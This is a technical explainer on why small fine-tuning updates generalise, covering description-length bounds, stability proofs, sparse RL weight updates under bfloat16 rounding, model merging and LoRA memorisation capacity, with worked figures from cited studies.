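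In a better-controlled test, Gröger and colleagues invented six rules that sort lists of made-up words into three groups, for example by the first letter, the number of words or the number of vowels. Before any fine-tuning, they checked whether a simple linear classifier could predict the right group from the model's internal state. They then trained a shift adapter on each rule in four models, and it learned the rule only where the classifier had succeeded. On the vowel rule, the classifier failed and the shift adapter stayed near chance (one in three). On Llama-3.2-3B, a rank-8 LoRA reached 43% on that rule and a rank-64 LoRA 55%, so extra trainable numbers helped when the pretrained model lacked the ability.

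## From a smaller hypothesis space to a guarantee about unseen data

An update of 26 bytes can't store the answers to 7,500 word problems. If such an update lets a model solve many more of them, it must have changed something general, and the model should do better on new problems too. Learning theory formalises this reasoning with an upper bound on the generalisation gap that depends on the number of bits in the update.

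### From one model to every model

Suppose someone fixes a model in advance and tests it on m examples drawn independently from one source. Its true error is its error rate over everything the source could produce. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the sample makes the model look better than it is by t or more:

P(true error ≥ measured error + t) ≤ e^(−2mt²)

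With 7,500 examples, the right-hand side equals 5% when t is 0.014. So with 95% confidence, the true error is at most 1.4 percentage points above the measured error.

Training breaks the condition that the model comes first. It searches a large set of models for one that does well on these particular examples, and the winner may owe part of its score to luck. The solution is to give every model in the set its own margin, and to make it unlikely that any of them exceeds its margin. The chance that at least one of many events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. It is therefore enough to divide the permitted failure probability δ among the models. If model h gets a share P(h), and the shares add up to at most 1, then setting e^(−2mt²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives its margin:

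t(h) = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The shares can be anything, provided that nobody looks at the data before setting them. Code lengths are a convenient choice. Take a code that writes every possible update as a string of bits, with no string forming the start of another, and give an update of C bits the share 2^(−C). Kraft's inequality guarantees that these shares add up to at most 1. In the simplest case, every update takes exactly C bits, so there are at most 2^C of them, each with an equal share. Since ln(1/P(h)) is then C ln 2, the following holds for all updates at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

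true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

C is the description length of the update. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof and applies the result to language models. The result is a simple PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), where the shares P(h) are called a prior. More general PAC-Bayes bounds also cover procedures that end with a random choice among several models.

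Under this formula, a guarantee is possible only if the update takes fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example, because otherwise the margin is at least 100 points. A margin of 10 points requires about 35 examples for every bit.

### Three updates

For the 13-number TinyLoRA update, C is 13 × 16 = 208 bits. Multiplying by ln 2 gives 144, and ln(1/0.05) adds 3. Dividing 147 by 15,000, twice the number of training problems, and taking the square root gives 0.099, or about 10 percentage points. The table compares this with two larger updates, all at δ = 0.05 and 16 bits per number.

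| Update | Description length | Training examples | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA, 13 numbers | 208 bits | 7,500 | 0.099 (10 points) |
| Rank-1 LoRA, 3 million numbers | 48 million bits | 7,500 | 47 (4,700 points) |
| Random mask, 13,000 weights | 208,000 bits | 1,000 | 8.5 (850 points) |

Suppose the TinyLoRA model solves 91% of its training problems, the same as its score on unseen ones. The bound then guarantees that it solves at least 81% of new problems, which is more than the 76% it scored before fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee because the bound already covers every update that any of them could have produced.

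The other two margins are vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Yet the model with the random mask clearly generalised. With 13,000 trainable weights out of 1.3 billion and 1,000 examples per task, it came within 3.5 points of full fine-tuning on unseen data. Rounding the weights more coarsely wouldn't make the bound useful, because even one bit per weight leaves a margin of 212 points. Counting parameters therefore can't explain why models with random masks generalise. The explanation must involve something the formula leaves out, such as where training starts and which solutions gradient descent tends to reach.

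### The price of choosing a mask

The random mask in the table adds nothing to the description length. Xu and Zhang draw their masks without looking at the data, so a decoder (the fixed procedure that turns the bits back into a model) can contain the mask from the start. The random matrices in TinyLoRA add nothing to it for the same reason.

If a mask is chosen from the training data, the description must also list the chosen positions. Choosing k weights out of n takes about k(log₂(n/k) + 1.44) bits. If k is 0.001% of n, log₂(n/k) is 16.6, so each position takes about 18 bits, more than the 16-bit value stored there. For 13,000 weights, this increases the description from 208,000 bits to about 443,000 and the margin from 8.5 to 12.4. Each position takes fewer bits in a denser mask, about 4.7 when the mask selects 10% of the model, as in one setting of Child-Tuning.

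Other ways of choosing a mask add fewer bits to the description. If someone drew 1,000 random masks, trained with each and kept the best, recording which mask won would take only 10 extra bits. A mask chosen with a separate dataset would again need no extra bits.

### Bounds based on intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan and colleagues applied this kind of argument to fine-tuning in 2020. Their theorem covers a model trained through d numbers and a fixed random projection. With high probability,

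true error ≤ training error + O(√(d/m))

The O notation omits a constant that doesn't depend on d, m or the size of the model. The proof adapts a 2018 result by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, in which a decoder may use a "helper string" that doesn't count toward the length of the description. Here the helper string contains the pretrained weights and the random seed that generates the projection. Only the d numbers count, so the bound doesn't depend on whether the model has a million weights or 355 million.

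The formula above gives actual margins, which the theorem does not. On MRPC, a paraphrase test with 3,700 training examples, RoBERTa-large needed 207 trainable parameters to reach 90% of full fine-tuning's score. At 16 bits per parameter, the margin is 56 points, which is useless on a task with two possible answers. On QQP, a question-matching test with 363,000 training examples, the model needed 774 parameters, and the margin is 11 points. The larger update has the better guarantee because its dataset is about a hundred times bigger.

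Aghajanyan and colleagues state that the theorem applies only to models trained in the small random subspace. Ordinary full fine-tuning might reach a solution that is equally simple in some sense, but they leave the proof to others.

*Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) gives a similar bound for LoRA with random factors. With rank r and N examples, the generalization gap grows at most like √(r/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the rank therefore doubles the bound, and it takes four times as many examples to bring it back down. The gap does grow at this rate for some data, so no better general bound is possible.

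### Pretraining through a small update

Lotfi and colleagues computed actual bounds for pretraining, which is harder because the starting weights are random. They trained GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, on a large collection of web pages. Their method, SubLoRA, generates the entries of LoRA's thin matrices from a shorter trained vector through a random projection. They then rounded the vector's entries to 11 or 17 levels and compressed the result.

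Lotfi and colleagues made two changes to apply the basic argument to text. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so they counted whole documents as examples. Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with an upper limit, which the usual loss lacks, so they mixed every prediction with a small uniform probability for each token in the vocabulary.

The loss is the average number of bits the model needs per token, and random guessing needs 15.62. The SubLoRA model was guaranteed to need at most 12.12. Its guaranteed error rate for the most likely next token was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for guessing. These guarantees are better than guessing but weak, and the SubLoRA model often wrote ungrammatical text. Larger models, with 354 to 849 million weights, had slightly better guarantees of 11.95 to 12.10 bits per token. Their guaranteed error rates ranged from 95.99% to 96.69%, with no consistent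 improvement.

Lotfi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on two classification tasks with SubLoRA, training 30,000 numbers. On QQP, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 35.27% when starting from pretrained weights and 71.72% when starting from random ones. On CoLA, the grammar test, the bounds were 38.89% and 53.42%. Pretraining therefore shortens the description that a task needs or lowers the training error. Lotfi and colleagues compare the bounds with a coin toss, but always giving the more common answer is a better baseline. Its error rate is about 37% on QQP, where about 63% of the pairs don't match, and about 30% on CoLA, where about 70% of the sentences are acceptable. The pretrained model's guarantee is slightly better than that baseline on QQP and worse on CoLA.

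The CoLA figure also shows that compression kept little of the trained vector. With about 8,500 examples, a bound of 38.89% requires the 30,000 numbers to fit into fewer than about 3,700 bits, or an eighth of a bit each, so nearly all of them must have had the same value after rounding.

### Guarantees for reinforcement learning

In RL, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so its reward depends on random sampling as well as on which prompts are in the training set. Zhu and colleagues handle the sampling with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a certain kind of random noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest result. This gives each token exactly the probability it would have under ordinary sampling. The noise can be drawn in advance, independently of the update. Once it is fixed, the answer depends only on the prompt and the update, so the earlier argument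 applies. This method widens the margin by a factor of 1 + 1/√n for n answers per prompt, which is a 12.5% increase with their 64 answers.

To keep the description short, they computed the bound for the TinyLoRA student of Qwen3.5-4B, which was trained to imitate an RL-trained teacher. The student had 16 numbers in each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in all. They rounded each number to one of five values and then compressed the result. Storing the five values took 80 bits, and recording which of ten rounding schemes they had used took 4 more.

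The final descriptions took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The programming and general-knowledge students had the shortest descriptions because more than 80% of their numbers had rounded to a single value near zero.

At δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The formula accounts for the gap to the student's accuracy. For the maths student, a 7,726-bit description and 456,285 training problems give a margin of about 8.6 points. Zhu and colleagues estimated its training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems, which adds another 2.2 points. For database queries, the description was slightly longer, but there were 2.5 million examples, so the total margin is about 6 points.

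These guarantees rely on very large datasets. If the maths student had trained on 7,500 problems, the same 7,726 bits would have given a margin of about 67 points. Fine-tuners worry most about overfitting when they have a thousand examples or so. With that few examples, keeping the margin near 10 points would mean using only a few dozen bits.

The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the final update, however many parameters were trained to find it. The teacher has millions of trained parameters and no useful guarantee of its own, but the student's guarantee is valid however the student was trained. Zhu and colleagues found that searching with more parameters helped. Training the TinyLoRA model directly by RL gave a worse bound, 15% lower on average. Rank-1 LoRA on the same base model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding they tried.

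This weakens the link between the mathematics and partial fine-tuning. The theory favours updates with short descriptions, but it gives no reason to freeze weights during training. Someone could fine-tune all the weights, compress the result and get the same guarantee, as long as the compressed model still performed well on the training data.

### An 80-bit supervised update

Supervised fine-tuning can also produce very small updates if the pretrained model already does most of the task. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) fine-tunes models that check whether another model's answers are safe. For the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard 3, the smallest update has one trained number for each of the 32 layers. Each number is minus one, zero or one times a shared scale, so it takes 2 bits. The shared scale takes 16 bits, which brings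 the total to 80. Earlier versions stored a separate scale for every layer and took 576 bits, most of them for the scales.

With 1,000 examples, the basic formula gives an 80-bit update a margin of 17 points. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula that accounts for the training error, which reduces the margin to about 7 points if the judge makes no mistakes on its training data. Among the methods they compared, the shared scale gave the best guarantee in all 40 combinations of five judge models, four datasets and two measures of error. The guarantees depended more on the complexity of the update than on the size of the judge. But these models were already capable judges before this fine-tuning. For a task that the pretrained model can't do, an 80-bit update would probably leave a large training error and therefore a high bound.

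### What the bounds assume

A bound limits the gap but doesn't predict it. The margin for 13 numbers is 10 points, but the actual gap could be zero, and a method with a wider margin could have a smaller gap. Lotfi and colleagues' pretraining results show that comparing bounds can be very misleading. Training all of GPT-2's weights gave a guarantee of 70.76 bits per token, far worse than random guessing, but the model's loss on unseen text was 4.35 bits per token. The SubLoRA model with the best guarantee had a loss of 10.53.

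So a vacuous bound for full fine-tuning shows only that the code in use needs too many bits to describe the update, not that full fine-tuning overfits. Most codes assign the same 16 bits to every weight, but a code that favoured small movements away from θ0 could describe many full updates in fewer bits. Wilson's argument for large hypothesis spaces with a preference for simple solutions relies on the same freedom to choose P(h).

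A fine-tuner can also get a guarantee for a particular model without restricting the update. With 1,000 labelled examples, they could train every weight on 500 and test on the other 500. Hoeffding's inequality for a single model then gives a margin of 5.5 points, compared with 17 points for an 80-bit update trained on all 1,000. Lamb and colleagues reply that holding out data is a serious drawback when labels are scarce, and that a test score doesn't explain why a model generalises. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) also accept a looser bound. They leave the model's weights unchanged and base their bound on how many internal features it uses, and they concede that the plain Hoeffding bound would be tighter. Description-length bounds are therefore most useful as a possible explanation of generalisation, but they have to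 fit the cases that people care about, and they fit TinyLoRA but not random masks.

The argument also requires the decoder, which includes the pretrained model, to be independent of the training examples. Suppose a model memorised all 7,500 problems and their answers in pretraining, and fine-tuning only switched on its recall. The update could be encoded in a single bit, the training error would be zero, and the formula would give a margin of 1.6 points. But the model might still fail on new problems. The formula doesn't count the bits that store the answers, because they are in θ0.

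This is a practical concern for the 13-number result, because Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. It also applies to Zhu and colleagues' bounds, because their general-knowledge set includes public benchmarks several years older than Qwen3.5, and much of their maths data was public by 2024. They list two limitations, neither of which is contamination. A safer test would use problems written after the base model's pretraining ended.

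The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. Zhu and colleagues tested each student on the other three subjects, using fresh labelled data for each. In nine of the 12 combinations, the guarantee was above the base model's accuracy. The maths student did best, with a guarantee on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. The database student's guarantee on maths was 4 points below the base model's accuracy. These results could not have been deduced from the original bounds, so a company whose customers start asking different questions would have to measure again.

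### The stability argument

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, offer a defence of partial fine-tuning that doesn't count bits. They ask how much the loss on a training example would change if that example had been missing from the training set. If the change is small, the model didn't depend much on having seen the example, so it should do about as well on examples it has never seen. Learning theorists call this property stability. The proof that freezing weights improves it has four steps:

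1. Freezing weights is the same as requiring their squared distance from θ0 to be zero. Replace this requirement with a penalty equal to the squared distance.
2. Average the penalty over all random masks that leave a fraction p of the weights trainable. Each weight is frozen with probability 1 − p, so the average penalty is (1 − p) times the squared distance of all the weights from θ0.
3. The penalty makes the loss curve upwards in every direction, with a curvature of at least Λ + 2(1 − p), where Λ is the smallest curvature of the training loss on its own. Removing one of n examples can then move the minimum by at most 2ρ / ((Λ + 2(1 − p))n). Here ρ is the fastest rate at which the loss on one example can change as the weights move.
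4. Multiply by ρ again to get the largest change in the loss on the missing example, 2ρ² / ((Λ + 2(1 − p))n).

A standard theorem turns this into a bound on the generalisation gap. If L is the largest possible loss, then with probability 1 − δ the gap is at most

√((L² + 24Lρ² / (Λ + 2(1 − p))) / 2nδ)

Lowering p makes the bound smaller, but only slightly. With L = 1, ρ = 1, Λ = 0, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.50 when half the weights are trainable, 0.38 at 10%, and 0.36 at both 0.5% and 0.001%. The bound stops improving when p is very small, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't explain any difference between a 0.5% mask and a 0.001% mask. A realistic value of ρ for a large network could also make all these figures vacuous.

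The averaging in step 2 is a more serious problem. It replaces the frozen-weight model with one in which every weight can move but is mildly penalized for moving. This is the distance penalty that did nearly as well as Child-Tuning on BERT in one comparison, so the theorem supports that penalty at least as much as it supports masks. A real mask does not penalize the weights it leaves free, and the proof does not rule out a sharp dependence on single examples through those weights.

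The proof also assumes that training reaches an exact minimum and that removing one example leads to a nearby minimum. The second assumption is already much of what stability means. In a large network with many separate minima, removing one example could lead training to an entirely different minimum.

Fu and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on seven small language tasks with ten random seeds, comparing full fine-tuning with a random mask that left 0.5% of the weights trainable. Full fine-tuning averaged 74.78 and the random mask 74.55, although they describe the random mask as better. Scores varied slightly less between seeds with the random mask (the average standard deviation was 2.46, against 2.60 for full fine-tuning). In a second experiment, closer to the theorem, they removed a random 10% of the training data in each run. The random mask averaged 74.83 and full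 fine-tuning 74.81, with standard deviations of 2.38 and 2.83. These results mildly support the claim that the random mask is more stable, but not that it is more accurate.

Their own method did better, averaging 77.12 in the first experiment and 76.40 in the second. It trains the weights whose squared gradients are largest early in training. Its mask therefore depends on the data, so the average over random masks in step 2 doesn't apply to it. They varied the method's trainable fraction from 2% to 0.02%. Below a certain point, scores fell sharply on both the training and test data because too few weights were trainable to fit the task.

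## How much of the model full fine-tuning actually changes

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, but some may stay the same. If a developer has published a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, anyone can subtract one set from the other to get the update Δ. The sparsity of Δ is the share of its entries that are zero.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports how many weights stayed the same in released models whose developers had left every weight trainable. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

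| Model | Training method | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% |

GRPO and PRIME reward a model's new answers. DPO and KTO learn from stored answers already marked as better or worse, and Mukherjee and colleagues count them as RL too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with RL for more than 8,000 steps, so short training can't be the whole explanation.

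Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights. Only the layer normalisation parameters, which rescale the signals between layers, hardly changed. Changing 4% of a 7-billion-weight model still means changing 280 million weights. Training could have changed any of the weights, so the hypothesis space is as large as in any other full fine-tuning run. This kind of sparsity is therefore no reason to expect less overfitting.

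### Retraining only the weights that changed

If RL changes only a fifth of the weights, perhaps it needs only those. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. Run RL with every weight free, and mark the weights that changed.
2. Return to the starting model and freeze every unmarked weight.
3. Repeat the run with the same data and settings.

With PRIME, the retrained model scored 72.2 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the fully trained model scored 69.8. With DPO, the retrained model averaged 41.9 over five tests and the fully trained model averaged 40.3. The MATH500 difference is 12 problems, which could be due to chance, so it is safest to conclude that freezing did no visible harm.

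They also compared the two PRIME models weight by weight and found that 90.5% of the values agreed. Most of this agreement is automatic, because the mask freezes exactly the weights that the full run left unchanged. If the full run left 77% of the weights unchanged, as in the released Eurus-2 model, the two models agreed on only about three fifths of the rest.

The procedure saves no compute by itself, because finding the mask takes a full fine-tuning run. It could save compute if one run's mask worked for the next. Two DPO runs that differed only in random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Reusing a mask would therefore freeze about 40% of the weights that the new run would have changed.

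### Familiar and unfamiliar text

The contrast between RL and SFT seems to depend on whether the model learns from its own text. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight maths model by SFT on its own correct answers, and about 91% of its weights stayed the same. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model's outputs made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). Many of these comparisons use public models whose other training settings may also differ.

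Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Let F be the Fisher information of a weight, here measured on the model's own outputs, and let g be the average gradient for that weight. Then

|g| ≤ s √F

where s depends on the training method. In RL, s comes from how much the reward varies between attempts at the same prompt, and with rewards of 0 and 1 it can't exceed 0.5. In SFT, it measures how far the demonstrations are from what the model would write. If the training set has one fixed solution for a prompt, and the model gives that solution a probability of one in a million, s is about 1,000. The formula therefore permits far larger gradients in SFT on unfamiliar text.

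Small gradients don't explain why weights stay unchanged, though. Adam rescales gradients, so a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as far per step as one with a large gradient. Zhang and colleagues accordingly limit their result to the gradient at a single step.

### What a 16-bit weight cannot record

Computers usually store the weights of large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the power of two and seven for the remaining digits. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Between 1/128 and 1/64, neighbouring values are 0.000061 apart, so a weight of 0.01 is stored as 0.0100098.

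Suppose training adds 0.000003, a typical step in RL. The result, 0.0100128, is much closer to 0.0100098 than to the next value up, 0.0100708, so the computer rounds it back to 0.0100098. A change must exceed half the spacing, or about 0.00003, to alter the stored weight. This threshold is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) uses 1/256 as a rule of thumb.

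If the training software keeps only the bfloat16 weights, rounding permanently erases the small step. Most RL software instead keeps a master copy in float32, which has much finer spacing. It adds each step to the master copy and rounds a second copy to bfloat16 for the model's computations. After 11 steps of 0.000003 in the same direction, the total passes the threshold and the rounded weight jumps to its next value. If the steps keep reversing direction, the rounded weight may never change.

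Miahi and Belilovsky measured how many weights change at each step of RL training in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. About 99% of the gradients were nonzero at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same. Their runs became unstable at learning rates above 0.000005, and at the lower rates that worked, most updates were too small to change a weight after rounding to bfloat16.

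Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *SparseRL-Sync*) measured how many weights of a 30-billion-weight model change per training step in four number formats. On average, a step changed 99.5% of the weights in float32, 2.4% in FP16 (which has three more digit bits than bfloat16), 0.6% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in the 8-bit format FP8. The share of changed weights therefore varies more than a thousandfold with the format. In large RL systems, the training machines must keep sending new weights to the machines that generate answers. Sending only the changed values cuts this traffic by a factor of 60 to 100, but the training machines still compute a gradient for every weight.

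### A count that follows the number format

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 therefore counts as unchanged, although more than a hundred representable values lie between the two. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a weight as unchanged only if its bfloat16 value stays the same. By this count, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%.

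The counting rule accounts for much of the difference from the earlier figures. For DeepScaleR, a maths model with 1.5 billion weights, 53.8% of the weights are unchanged by the exact count and 77.4% by the fixed tolerance used in *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened their own tolerance, the figure for Eurus 7B fell from 96.0% to 71.8%. RL still changes far fewer weights than SFT, but in some RL-trained models most of the weights did change. The lowest unchanged shares, 36% and 38%, come from two versions of a model trained for thousands of steps on a wide mixture of tasks.

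Zhu, Zhang and colleagues then raised the learning rate so that fewer updates would be lost to rounding, and the sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite an experiment by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues in which storing the weights in float32 removed most of the sparsity without improving task performance. The dense gradients and the float32 results contradict Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that about 70% of the weights stay untouched throughout RL. Training produces updates for nearly all the weights, but only some of those updates survive rounding to bfloat16.

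### Why changes land in the same places

Rounding doesn't obviously explain why separate runs change the same weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five RL models that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but were trained on different data with different algorithms. For pairs of runs, they took the weights in one middle layer that at least one run had changed and measured the share that both had changed. The average was 55% to 60%, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

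They explain the pattern in three parts, which they call gates:

1. RL trains on the model's own outputs and moves its output probabilities only slightly at a time. For small steps, the shift in the probabilities is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is now the matrix of Fisher information for all the weights. A limit on the shift therefore limits Δ.
2. The same limit allows longer steps in directions that hardly affect the outputs. With a limit of 0.005, a step can be 0.01 long in a direction with Fisher information 100, and 0.1 long in a direction with Fisher information 1. They argue that RL therefore avoids a matrix's principal directions, the ones along which it acts most strongly.
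3. Bfloat16 hides the small changes that remain elsewhere, so a preference for some weights looks like sparsity.

The limit on step size is proved under stated assumptions. The claim about flat directions is more tentative, because the limit allows movement in them but does not require it.

Rounding alone could also explain much of the evidence on which positions change. The rounding threshold is proportional to a weight's size, so a smaller update is enough to change the stored value of a small weight, and all five runs started with the same small weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues do find that visible changes favour small weights and avoid "principal" ones, which are the largest entries in an approximation of the weight matrix built from its strongest directions.

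They tested their account by altering two layers of a 4-billion-weight model without changing its outputs. In both layers they rotated two of the attention matrices, and in one they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer. After RL, the changes in those two layers overlapped with those of an unaltered run only as much as expected by chance, while the changes in the untouched layers still agreed. The positions of the changes evidently depend on the individual entries of the pretrained matrices, not just on the function they compute. But rotating a matrix also changes the sizes of its entries, and reordering the heads moves entries to new positions, so the rounding explanation predicts a loss of overlap too.

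Comparing whole matrices gives better evidence that RL avoids the principal directions. RL barely rotated these directions, while SFT rotated them substantially, even in two 14-billion-weight models with similar maths scores. RL's smaller steps may explain some of this difference.

### Choosing the weights before RL starts

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues next ran RL on the 1.5-billion-weight model with different groups of weights frozen. They chose each group using only the pretrained weights, without an earlier training run. The scores below are averages over four maths benchmarks.

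| Weights free to change | Share free | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score, about 1.5 points below training the other half. No mask did better than training all the weights, and the random mask scored only about two points lower. This ranking fits the paper's explanation, but the differences are small given that the benchmarks include two competitions with only 30 questions each.

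They also tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from each weight matrix's principal directions. In RL it did no better than ordinary LoRA, and its training often collapsed at high learning rates. Principal directions can still work for RL, however, since Morris and colleagues' TinyLoRA builds its updates from them and gets most of the gain from RL.

Zhang and colleagues found that RL can work while training a much smaller set of weights. They estimated Fisher information from 800 answers that Qwen3-1.7B wrote before any RL, then trained only the highest-ranked weights. Training 0.1% of the weights achieved 85% of full RL's improvement on MATH-500, averaged over four runs, and training 5% achieved 99%. Random masks of the same size did much worse, though their learning rate may have been too low, as in other comparisons with sparse random masks. The ranking was fairly stable, with about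 73% of the top 0.1% of weights still in that group after 1,000 steps of full training.

Finding this mask requires 800 answers instead of a complete RL run. Zhang and colleagues still used dense computation, so they saved no memory or time, but software written for sparse updates could. Their result seems to conflict with the claim that RL avoids sensitive directions, because weights with high Fisher information affect the outputs most. Both could be true if full RL spreads its visible changes over many small, insensitive weights, while a run limited to a few weights does best with the sensitive ones. In that case, the weights that change in a full run would be a poor guide to the weights that a restricted run needs.

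### Merging RL-trained models

Merging experiments suggest that RL runs don't all have to change the same few weights in the same way. Merging combines two models' updates to the same starting weights, so if the updates were similar, the merged model should score about as well as the two separate models. Wu and colleagues merged pairs of 7-billion-weight maths models trained by RL. In one pair, the separate models averaged 89.1% on GSM8K and 76.3% on the harder MATH benchmark. Averaging their weights produced a model that scored 82.4% and 63.0%, lower than the model both had started from (86.0% and 71.5%).

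Merging a pair of SFT models instead raised accuracy above the parents' average, from 86.5% to 94.2% on GSM8K and from 58.5% to 71.9% on MATH. The MATH gain is large mainly because one parent scored only 45.5%, and the merged model barely beat the other parent. With 1.5-billion-weight models, every merging method lowered the SFT pair's MATH score too. RAM, which *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) proposed for merging RL-trained agents, scored below the parents' average in all 12 of its comparisons.

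RL changed 14.3% of the weights in one of the two 7-billion-weight models and 23.3% in the other. By chance, 3.3% of the weights would have changed in both, but 11.5% did. The two updates had opposite signs in about half of those shared positions, as chance predicts. The runs therefore tended to visibly change the same weights, but not in the same direction. This is what one would expect if the size of a pretrained weight largely determines whether an update visibly changes it. The result also suggests that successful runs need not all find the same subnetwork.

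### Sparse but not low-rank

An update that changes only the diagonal of a 4096 by 4096 matrix alters 0.02% of the entries but has the maximum rank, 4,096, while a rank-1 update usually changes every entry. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sparse RL updates had, on average, more than 99% of the maximum rank, so a low-rank LoRA could not reproduce them exactly.

LoRA nevertheless often matches full fine-tuning in RL. One reason may be that rank counts every direction in an update, however weak. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma et al., 2026) studied on-policy distillation, where a model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. The updates were sparse and had full rank, but most of their strength lay in a few directions.

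Rounding can create the high rank. If it erases most entries of a low-rank update, the scattered entries that remain usually form a matrix of much higher rank. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a likely example in models that control robots. When the software updated the main matrices directly in bfloat16, 91% to 97% of their entries stayed the same. With a float32 master copy, 93% changed, and the update's median stable rank was 3.4. Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths of all directions divided by the largest squared strength, so this update was about as concentrated as one with three or four equally strong directions.

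Rounding had also hidden where the learning happened. With direct bfloat16 updates, RL seemed to work almost entirely through a few layers that the software kept in float32. With the master copy, tests that transplanted parts of the trained model showed that most of the gains came from the main matrices, which had looked nearly unchanged in storage.

A model fine-tuned in bfloat16 reaches its score with many weights still at their pretrained values, so that score didn't require changing them. But a float32 run would have changed nearly all of them. Different runs also leave different weights unchanged, so the weights one run leaves unchanged may not be safe to freeze in the next.

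## Where full fine-tuning still does better, and where equal scores hide differences

Most of the comparisons so far used small datasets, where a restricted update usually scored about as well as a full one. With more data, Xu and Zhang's sparser masks fell well behind on the full MultiRC set. A gap can come from too little capacity, slower learning or the wrong settings, and models with equal scores can still behave differently outside the test.

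### Datasets that outgrow the adapter

To find where LoRA stops matching full fine-tuning, Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two datasets, Tulu 3 (following instructions) and OpenThoughts 3 (worked reasoning), with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They tried a range of learning rates for each condition. They measured log loss because it gives cleaner curves than benchmark scores. Log loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the right next token.

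Under full fine-tuning, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the training steps lowered it by about the same amount. High-rank LoRA followed the same line. Lower ranks followed it at first and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks doing so soonest. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly. Each run passed over the data only once, so these results show how fast each method learns, but not whether LoRA overfits less when a small dataset is repeated many times.

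Thinking Machines attribute this to capacity. Earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a language model's loss on text it is seeing for the first time is usually about 1 bit per token. An adapter (LoRA's two trained matrices) with 10 million parameters could therefore memorise about 20 million tokens. This estimate overstates the capacity that learning requires, because a model can get better at a task without memorising the examples.

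Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity directly by training models to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes 11 bits to record, so a sequence contains 704 bits. Because random sequences have no pattern to learn, a trained model that can encode one in 100 bits must have stored the other 604. They increased the number of sequences until the total stored stopped rising. The totals below come from multiplying their figures for a model with 2.2 million weights.

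| What they trained | Trainable numbers | Bits stored per number | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 2,215,488 | 3.95 | 8.8 million |
| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | 196,608 | 3.40 | 670,000 |
| LoRA, rank 5, MLP layers only | 38,400 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention layers only | 36,864 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
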